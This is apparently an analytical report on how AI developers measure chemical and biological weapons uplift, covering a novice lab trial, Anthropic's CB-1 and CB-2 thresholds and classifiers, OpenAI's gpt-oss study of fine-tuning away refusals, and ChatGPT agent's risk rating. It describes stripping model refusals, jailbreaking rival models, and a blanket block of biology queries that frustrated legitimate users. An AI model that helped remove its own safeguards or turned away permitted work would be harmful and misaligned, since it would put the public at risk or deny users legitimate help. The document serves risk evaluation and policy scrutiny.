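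The chat records help explain why. Hong and colleagues report that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such errors are hard for a novice to spot. Heavy users of AI were no more likely than light users to keep cells alive.

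SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues conclude in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. Their summary chart shows the accuracy of advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026. In their illustration, a 2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model gets both right.

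If the novices' main obstacle was a lack of hands-on practice, better chatbots would change little and the 2025 result might hold for years. If it was wrong advice, the result could become outdated as soon as the advice improved. The transcripts support the second explanation for assembling DNA, where the errors were specific and newer models appear to avoid them, but they don't settle the question for the whole sequence. A novice with perfect advice could still contaminate the cells, and only another laboratory trial would show how often that happens.

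### Which claims the trial supports

The trial supports the fairly narrow claim that, in mid-2025, access to chatbots without classifiers raised novices' chance of completing three simplified virology tasks in eight weeks by no more than about 6 percentage points. These novices had little laboratory experience and four hours of AI training. Their chance of success could still have doubled from a low starting point, which could matter if many novices were trying.

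People who retell the result tend to drop this uncertainty and claim either a benefit or no effect. Olvera writes that people with AI did better on individual tasks but saw "no meaningful improvement" in completing the workflow. The claim about individual tasks is too strong, because none of those differences was significant among all 153 participants and the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA. The workflow result was too imprecise to exclude a doubling, so it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

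The claim doesn't cover experts. A trained biologist can spot a wrong sequence and ask better questions, so the errors that held novices back might delay an expert by only a few minutes. Or an expert might gain less than a novice, having less to learn. The trial has no data on either possibility, or on state programmes, whose staff are experts with better equipment and more time. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and had a member on the trial team, notes that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. It expects studies of expert teams to be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at a new design is harder to define.

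The result also does not extend to AI agents or to software that connects a model to laboratory equipment, since the participants used chatbots and did the work themselves. Partly for this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

The tasks also limit the claim. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. The virus was simpler to make than influenza, and nobody had to turn it into a weapon. These conditions made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, but having only eight weeks and not being allowed to study the tasks at home made it harder. It isn't clear whether the trial overstates or understates the help that AI would give outside a study, and METR leaves that question open.

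The trial's date may be its most important limit. METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial, and developers had released more by the time the results appeared. As of autumn 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Anyone who cites the Active Site result as evidence about a current model therefore assumes that better advice wouldn't have changed the outcome, and the transcript analysis gives reason to doubt that.

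Repeating the trial would be slow but not especially expensive. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure for the cost of one leading set of biology test questions, and took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model released in between. It accepts that this plan works only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after a trial finds a danger, which excludes models with open weights.

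## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: risk stated by class of attacker

The Active Site trial tested novices and left open how much AI helps experts and states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, refers to all three groups. Anthropic writes in its summary that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the same paragraph, it judges that the model does not cross CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The two statements are compatible only because CB-2 isn't a threshold for uplift.

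### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is available to everyone, and Anthropic runs extra classifiers on it that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app tells the user. In the API, the request fails by default, although developers can choose to have the weaker model answer. As long as the classifiers work, someone who asks Fable 5 a dangerous biology question gets either Opus 4.8's help or no help.

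The classifiers have also changed since launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company first blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. After an update on 7 August, about 85% fewer biology requests were passed to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. A statement made in June about Fable 5's biological risk therefore describes a more restricted product than the one offered under that name since August.

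On 1 September Anthropic announced the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as one model with two levels of safeguards. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in one passage and none in another. Anthropic also writes that it ran all the evaluations in the catastrophic risks section on the final model, but two pages later it writes that the expert tests used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic was clearer in June, when it added in a footnote that it hadn't directly compared the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5.

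### What CB-1 and CB-2 measure

CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree is one example of such a background. This attacker resembles the participants in the Active Site trial.

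To cross CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, a model has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently holds back their development. Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team that would normally have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The model would cross CB-2 if the team could use it instead of the specialist and get from design to deployment.

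Suppose such a team has a 2% chance of success alone, 20% with the specialist, and 8% with the model instead of the specialist (all figures invented). The model quadruples the team's chance of success, which is significant uplift, but it adds only a third of what the specialist would have added. It therefore hasn't replaced the specialist, and CB-2 hasn't been crossed. This is essentially Anthropic's position on Mythos 5, which it expects to speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success" without replacing most kinds of world-class expertise.

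CB-2's wording also misses uplift to a team that already employs the specialist, because the model hasn't replaced anyone. If the model raises such a team's chance of success from 20% to 30%, the uplift is 10 percentage points, more than in the first case. State weapons programmes are the attackers most likely to have such specialists on staff.

CB-2 also used to depend on how much a model could help attackers. Under the older wording, a model qualified if it could "significantly help threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the weapons had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. This wording appears in *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the April 2026 report for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed it on 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Fable 5, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds.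 Anthropic said the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of companies' documents, records that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

Replacing "help" with "substitute" is more than a clarification. Mythos 5 might still have stayed below the old threshold, since Anthropic doesn't say that the uplift it found extends to weapons far worse than COVID-19. But under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to write "significantly uplift" in one sentence and "not crossed" in the next. Anthropic applied the change openly, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged both the possible uplift and the new threshold in its August risk report. Anthropic also didn't use the verdict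 to justify lighter protection, since it launched Fable 5 with biology almost entirely blocked.

### The evidence on well-resourced teams

The strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might cross CB-2 came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders guessed that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

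Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every pair had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how large the advantage would have been without it. The exercise was also so small that, if generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance.

For the September report, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The two exercises suggest that generalists with the model can come close to specialists on this task. They don't show which group is better or how much of the similarity is due to the model.

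Two trials in June dealt with weapons directly. In one, five teams of three (a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a heavy user of language models) planned biological attacks. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no comparison group for this trial, so the uplift is the teams' own impression. The other trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic calls the gain "significant" but gives no scores or statistical test. The baseline group had only three people, so one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the gain.

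Expert opinion is the other main source. In September the experts rated the help they got on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists gave the model a 3, which put it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. CB-2 requires roughly a 4, and Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given any model that score. The scale suits the threshold well, but the ratings are imprecise, since the chemists' scores differed by as much as three points.

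Some computer-based tests had larger or better-defined baselines. In one test, which required predicting the properties of RNA sequences and designing new ones, Mythos 5 beat at least three quarters of 57 skilled human participants on both parts. Anthropic describes this test as an early indicator, necessary but not sufficient, because designing a sequence is only one part of developing a weapon.

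Anthropic gives two main reasons for leaving Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans even after detecting flaws in them and overlooking how errors build up over a long project. These weaknesses affect whether it can replace a top specialist, whose value lies largely in new ideas and in knowing which plans will fail. In September Anthropic found both weaknesses again and added that the model sometimes misrepresented published findings in ways that only someone familiar with the field would catch.

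Anthropic also points out that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and repeated attempts, and that performance falls quickly without them. This is a good reason to expect less from an ordinary user, but it is less convincing for CB-2, where the attacker is a well-resourced team that can hire people with those skills.

Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version that the September experts used than in the finished Mythos 5.1, so removing the refusals may have hidden some of the model's capability instead of revealing it. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the final version and that the problem modestly lowers its confidence.

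### Novices and the burden of proof

For the less skilled attacker, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having passed CB-1, but doesn't claim to have found uplift. It says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes, and it would need compelling evidence to treat the model as not having passed.

The policy goes back to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to a summary of that model's *System card*, Anthropic couldn't rule out the level of uplift that called for its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, so it released the model with them. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. The Active Site trial, which included Claude Opus 4, was too small to show whether the precaution had been necessary.

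A model therefore counts as CB-1 unless Anthropic can show that it isn't, but as CB-2 only if the evidence shows that it is. This makes some sense, because stricter rules on advanced biology keep more scientists with legitimate work from using the model. But a reader who sees "CB-1 yes, CB-2 no" would reasonably assume that both answers met the same standard of proof.

Some of the evidence for CB-1 also concerns people with more training than the attackers it covers. Anthropic supports the designation by saying the model's information could "save even domain experts substantial time", but the reviewers found that the model's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. Anthropic describes no June trial in which people with only an undergraduate degree worked with the model. The biology teams it calls "non-expert" each included someone with a doctorate, as did the chemistry group.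 In the automated tests for CB-1, Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the experts' average. It passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on one of two long virology tasks and narrowly missed it on the other.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers classify attackers differently. OpenAI's levels below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's level comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

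| Threshold | Attacker | Weapon | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People or groups with basic technical training | Known | Help significantly |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team lacking a world-leading specialist | Novel | Take the specialist's place |
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known | Give meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
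| OpenAI Critical, first route | An expert | Novel and highly dangerous | Enable the expert to develop it |
| OpenAI Critical, second route | No human needed | Regulated or novel | Carry out the whole process through connected equipment |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Give uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

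CB-1 and OpenAI's High level describe nearly the same attacker. The thresholds for stronger attackers have less in common. OpenAI's first Critical route specifies an expert's skill but not money, while Google DeepMind's level specifies resources but not skill. Google DeepMind's level is also the only one in the table that depends on expected harm, so the number of likely attackers and the damage each could do affect whether a model reaches it. A model can cross Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds even if hardly anyone would try to misuse it.

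Suppose a helpful-only model raises the chance that a team of biologists with doctorates produces a workable plan for a novel weapon from 5% to 15%. A similar team that includes a world-leading specialist succeeds 40% of the time, and science graduates gain nothing from the model. (This finding and its figures are invented.) The three developers could classify it as follows:

| Developer | Classification |
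|---|---|
| Anthropic | Below CB-2, because the specialist is still worth far more than the model |
| OpenAI | Below High on this evidence; Critical if "enable" includes tripling an expert's chance, but not if it means making the impossible possible |
| Google DeepMind | Outside the threshold if the team is well funded; otherwise it depends on how many such teams exist and how much harm they could do |

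With the same data, Anthropic could truthfully report that the model had not reached its upper threshold, while OpenAI could report that the model had reached its own. If the model had instead given the graduates substantial help with a known weapon, all three developers would probably have raised an alarm. The choice of scheme matters most for skilled attackers, whose uplift is also the hardest to measure.

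### Tiers or one verdict

Chan and colleagues argue that developers should report uplift separately for each group of users and level of expertise, because the groups gain different things. Lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting, organised groups can turn information into action by pooling skills, and insiders can get around safeguards altogether. By these standards, Anthropic's June report is better than a bare "no meaningful uplift". Its main claims look like this when laid out by attacker:

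| Attacker | Obstacle in June 2026 | Anthropic's claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with basic technical training | Classifiers on Fable 5 | Significant help not ruled out; risk low but not negligible | Automated tests and expert opinion |
| A well-resourced team | Classifiers on Fable 5 | Significant uplift without safeguards; top specialists mostly not replaced | Small exercises and expert opinion |
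| A sophisticated state | Security around the weights | A significant chance of getting access if it made a determined attempt | Anthropic's own assessment |

The argument for a single verdict is that somebody has to decide whether to release the model, and a table of risks doesn't settle that question. A verdict is also easy to read, and outsiders can hold the company to it. Tiers give a developer more room to qualify a bad result or emphasise the most comforting row. Anthropic has nonetheless been moving away from yes-or-no thresholds. Its policy changes in February 2026 included less emphasis on them and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, from the same online notes on the Mythos Preview report.

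Summaries of these findings, including Anthropic's own, have also left out important qualifiers. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Behold Mythos!* told readers that Anthropic believes the model can't substitute for human expertise in developing chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had written that the model doesn't substitute for *most* forms of *world-class* expertise, and that in a few areas it may now do so. In August, Anthropic told the public that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to "a malicious actor", meaning capabilities such a person "could not find anywhere else". This statement doesn't specify the class of attacker, and it is stronger than trials with three people in the baseline group, or none, can support.

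The boundaries between the tiers are unclear. Anthropic doesn't define "well-resourced", and two graduates could change tiers by hiring a virologist, even if they learned nothing themselves. An attacker's skill also doesn't determine which safeguards they face. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that employed them had no screening that could stop even a CB-1 attacker. A novice employed by one of those vendors would have faced fewer obstacles than an expert using the public product, although Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it reviewed the conversations.

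The evidence on experts consists of small exercises and ratings, and there are no trials for states. Anthropic says it doesn't currently believe that states are prioritising attempts to get at the unprotected model, but outside readers can't check this. Anthropic also says it couldn't test whether the biological designs the model produced would work, though a state programme could.

These gaps are a reason to label each row as measured, rated by experts or assumed. Combining the rows into one verdict wouldn't fill the gaps. A yes-or-no verdict on the model also fits this release badly, because Anthropic allowed the public most uses but not most biology, and gave a few partners access with fewer restrictions. The verdict should apply to a particular product with its safeguards, such as "Fable 5 with the June classifiers", and the tiers should be published as the reasons for it.

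Observed misuse could eventually supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was distillation (training another model on a model's answers). But Fable 5 was public for less than three months of that period, and nearly all biology requests were blocked for most of that time. A state that had stolen the weights would also run the model on its own machines, where Anthropic can't see it.

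## gpt-oss: testing open weights after malicious fine-tuning

Anthropic could offer Fable 5 to the public partly because its classifiers stand between the user and the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that protection, so it has to find out what the model can do once someone removes its refusals. OpenAI tried to do this before releasing two text-only open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Its researchers acted as the attacker, training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and tested the result.

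OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below its High threshold in biology and cybersecurity. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. These conclusions rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

### Refusal rates and open weights

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give OpenAI's account of the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers had been estimating the harm of open-weight models by counting how often the models refused unsafe requests, and cite the Gemma and Llama 3 reports as examples. A refusal rate describes the version the developer published, but an attacker who has the weights doesn't have to use that version.

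In one test, OpenAI asked gpt-oss long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After training aimed only at removing the refusals, it scored 62.5%, compared with OpenAI's rough estimate of 20% for human experts. Reporting only the 0% score would have been accurate but misleading, and almost useless for judging the release.

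Researchers have developed ways to make open weights resist this kind of training, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an expert assessment of AI risks, cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid these defenses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to try, which makes highly motivated attackers the main concern. But Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" copies of many open models were already public, so attackers may not need the skill themselves.

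### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The study's attacker has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data in a dangerous field, and a large computing budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars). This attacker can train gpt-oss much further but can't build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate the most sophisticated version of this attacker, OpenAI used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models.

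The difference between altering a model and building one is smaller than it looks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. The assumed attacker therefore mostly lacks know-how, which spreads over time.

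OpenAI also asked outside experts, including METR, to review its methods. METR (2025) notes that nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that might have no bad intentions but retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to use. Wallace and colleagues accept that training a model for ordinary science can also give it dangerous skills, but their threat model did not include an actor on that scale.

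The scenario involves two attackers, a skilled group that alters the model and a novice who then uses it. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help to novices, but a novice wouldn't run a multimillion-dollar training programme. The experiment measured how capable a skilled group could make the model. It didn't measure how much a novice would gain from using it, because it compared models' scores rather than people's success with and without a model. Most of the tests also use harmless questions as stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack.

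The researchers fine-tuned the model in two ways. One rewarded it for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. The other was meant to make it better at dangerous subjects. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill on which early versions trailed experts the most. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They described the methods only in outline and kept the altered models private.

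### The biology scores

The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues charted for OpenAI's four main biology tests. "Tacit knowledge" is a multiple-choice test, and "threat questions" are the long written questions described above. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the error in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench has the same task, but uses procedures that experts had used themselves and that aren't online.

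| Model | Tacit knowledge | Threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fully tuned, with browsing | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, no refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
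| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The last three models are open-weight rivals from other developers, and o3 is a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. (The text of the paper puts the tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but the charted scores and the model card both put o3 ahead. At that distance it hardly matters.)

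Wallace and colleagues plotted 95% confidence intervals for these scores and warn that some are several points wide. The number of questions in each test gives a rough upper limit on the uncertainty. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the 95% interval around the tuned model's 28.2% is at most about 20% to 37%, which is entirely below the median expert's 42%. TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so the interval around 25.7% could run from about 14% to 38%, which includes the expert baseline of 36.4%. The claim that the tuned model trails experts is therefore solid on ProtocolQA but less certain on TroubleshootingBench.

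The baselines also differ in kind. On the tacit knowledge test, the 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, which every model in the table beats. Depending on the baseline, a reader could truthfully say that gpt-oss outperforms strong experts on this test or that it falls short of them.

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The extra biology training then added less than five points on every test, and only 0.3 on tacit knowledge. gpt-oss may already have been near the limit of what further training could bring out, since OpenAI had trained it extensively before the experiment. Or the extra training may not have been very good. Wallace and colleagues concede that their dataset was small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, and that restoring the hazardous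 documents they had filtered out of the original training data might have helped more.

The paper has some evidence for the first reading. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. If halving the material hurt performance so little, restoring it may not help much. But the comparison tests the reduction in ordinary biology data, not what an attacker could gain by restoring the hazardous documents, so that part of the worst case remains unknown.

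### The hacking scores

The cybersecurity half tested models on contest puzzles and five simulated networks. In each puzzle, the model has to break into a small practice system and find hidden text. The networks require a chain of steps. On the professional-level puzzles, the tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. It scored slightly higher than the released model, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. On the networks, no model completed any scenario without hints.

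The intervals in this half are narrower than they should be. Wallace and colleagues label them 95% intervals but calculate them from the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose only 90% of the results. They also resample the model's attempts at a fixed set of puzzles, so the intervals don't include how much the results might vary with a different set.

The released model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, unlike in biology. Browsing didn't help much. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. They ran the model with fairly simple software, and better software might fix some of these weaknesses without changing the weights. The model card therefore describes the scores as probable lower bounds.

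An attacker can also keep trying. A puzzle counts as solved if any of 12 attempts works, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They think this many attempts could be practical for a well-resourced attacker looking for flaws in open-source code on their own machines. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would risk giving the attacker away. The same model could therefore be more useful for one kind of attack than for another, which a single cyber score doesn't show.

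### Below High, and little added

"Below High" is a claim about the model's absolute capability, while "little added" compares the model with whatever else is available. On an invented scale where 50 marks the High level, a tuned model that scores 60 when an existing open model also scores 60 adds nothing, but it is above High. A tuned model that scores 45 when the best existing open model scores 20 is below High, but it is a big advance for attackers. A developer who has established only one of these claims can't use it to support the other.

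For gpt-oss, the first claim depends on where the High threshold is, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or the reasons for them. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the tests, decided through what OpenAI calls a holistic process. It is some reassurance that gpt-oss stayed below o3, but METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which involves finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The verdict on gpt-oss therefore depended in large part on its inability to find such mistakes.

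After the reviewers' comments, OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, reran the models, added training data aimed at the skill ProtocolQA tests, and introduced TroubleshootingBench as a second test of that skill. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying dropping it would leave a major gap.

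The outside review was useful but narrow. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI also had to approve METR's published account. In the part about the thresholds, it asked METR to remove a passage that compared the published paper with an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but readers still have to rely on OpenAI's statements for the question that matters most to the first claim.

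The second claim depends on which models gpt-oss is compared with. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing. According to the model card, these two were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly moved the state of the art. In the table, including them cuts the tuned model's lead on tacit knowledge from 7 points to about 1. But both scored lower than R1 on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, so gpt-oss's leads there stayed at 4 and 7 points. Wallace and colleagues describe the TroubleshootingBench lead as statistically significant.

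The claim that gpt-oss added little is therefore weakest for the skill that mattered most in keeping it below High. The claim holds if it means that some open model came close on most of the tests, which is roughly how OpenAI put it. Wallace and colleagues write that the release may contribute a small amount of new biological capability, so it would be wrong to say that gpt-oss added nothing.

### Rivals tested as released

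OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what an attacker could get out of them. The rivals in the table also had no browser, although OpenAI used jailbreaks to get past their refusals on the threat questions. To estimate what browsing might add, the researchers tested a commercial research product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. In SecureBio's separate tests, the tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing.

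This flaw makes the second claim safer. An attacker can always use a rival model without fine-tuning it, so fine-tuning can only raise the best score they could get from it. If OpenAI had fine-tuned the rival models too, gpt-oss's lead would have shrunk or vanished.

If a fine-tuned R1 or Kimi K2 would score well above the figures in the table, then the existing risk was higher than anyone had measured, and the claim that gpt-oss added little to it is less reassuring for the public. The study can't show whether any rival would have crossed OpenAI's High level after the same fine-tuning.

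Models with equal scores can also differ in how dangerous they are. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16. A model that matches another's score but needs cheaper hardware is available to more attackers. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use and rates of false answers among the factors their comparison leaves out.

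### Many small steps

A finding of "little added" also faces the objection that small increases add up across releases. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, the tuned model scored 25.7%. Three later releases that each added 4 points would bring the score to 37.7%, above the 36.4% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. Because the benchmark has only 52 questions, each gain could be mistaken for noise, and all three developers could honestly report no clear improvement over the previous model.

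If attackers can already download an equally good model, withholding a new one protects nobody. Defenders of open release can correctly make this argument for a single release, but each later developer can make it too, so accepting it would allow the whole series of releases.

A better reply is to compare a model with those already public and also set a fixed ceiling on its risk. Wallace and colleagues raise the small-steps problem and say it is why developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss. If it sticks to the ceiling, it would have to stop at the third release in the example, even though a nearly identical model was already public. The objection therefore defeats an argument for release that rests only on comparison with rivals, but it doesn't defeat OpenAI's case for gpt-oss.

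The reply works only if the ceiling stays fixed, which nobody outside OpenAI can check while the thresholds are secret. The ceiling also has to apply to the model after fine-tuning and allow for measurement error, perhaps by requiring the top of the confidence interval to be below the ceiling. By the rough calculation above, gpt-oss might have narrowly failed that stricter rule on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI's ceiling also binds only OpenAI, and the argument that one more model makes no difference will be most tempting once another developer has released a model above the ceiling.

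That may happen soon. *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and said the gap was narrowing. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

### Reporting by other developers

Tse and colleagues argue that capability tests after hostile fine-tuning should be required before any open-weight release. They would go further than OpenAI did, because attackers can also compress a model, merge it with another or edit its weights directly, so a developer has to consider a range of possible altered versions.

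Few developers seem to have taken even the first step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026), a survey of unsolved research questions, names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors for which anyone had reported such tests before release. Other developers may have run unpublished tests. The survey also notes that little infrastructure exists for testing models after tampering, which makes the work harder for developers without OpenAI's resources.

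A general statement like this doesn't show which of the open-weight releases of 2026, such as DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6, Muse Glimmer and Mistral Large 4, came with tests after hostile fine-tuning and which came only with tests of the released version. That information has to come from each model's own report, and a report that gives only refusal rates or jailbreak results covers only the released version.

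A report that mentions malicious fine-tuning also needs to describe it. The phrase could cover anything from an afternoon spent removing refusals to a seven-figure training programme, and a low score means much more after the training programme. Readers need to know whether the testers only removed refusals or also tried to add skill, what budget, data and tools they had, and whether they fine-tuned the rival models in the same way.

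Cost does not justify skipping the test altogether. On the threat questions, removing the refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points that gpt-oss gained, and other researchers have removed refusals with very few examples. A small developer could at least remove the refusals and test the resulting model before publishing its weights.

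## ChatGPT agent: how browsing, code execution and scaffolding change a risk rating

OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser when it tested what an attacker could do with the model. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, it had launched ChatGPT agent, which has many more tools. The agent can search the web, click through sites, run code and read files from a user's connected accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. In April, OpenAI had judged o3, an earlier model in the same family, to be below that level.

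| System | Date | OpenAI's rating in biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium, "on the cusp" of High |
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High, still "on the cusp" |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | Treated as High |

The rating changed mainly because OpenAI became more cautious. The new tools helped with some tasks, but OpenAI's reports don't support the claim that they pushed the model over the threshold.

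### Tools, training and caution

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give novices the meaningful help that the company's High threshold requires. OpenAI applied the High rating as a precaution because it had measured a small improvement over models already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that small steps can add up across its own models, as they can across open-weight releases. Fortune wrongly told readers that the rating means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices.

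Browsing alone can't explain the change, because OpenAI had already tested o3 with browsing and without refusals in April. ChatGPT agent was also a new model, not o3 in different software. OpenAI came closest to separating the effects of training and tools when it compared the two models with browsing on and refusals off. On SecureBio's virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. On ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures, it scored higher than any other model but below the median expert's 42%.

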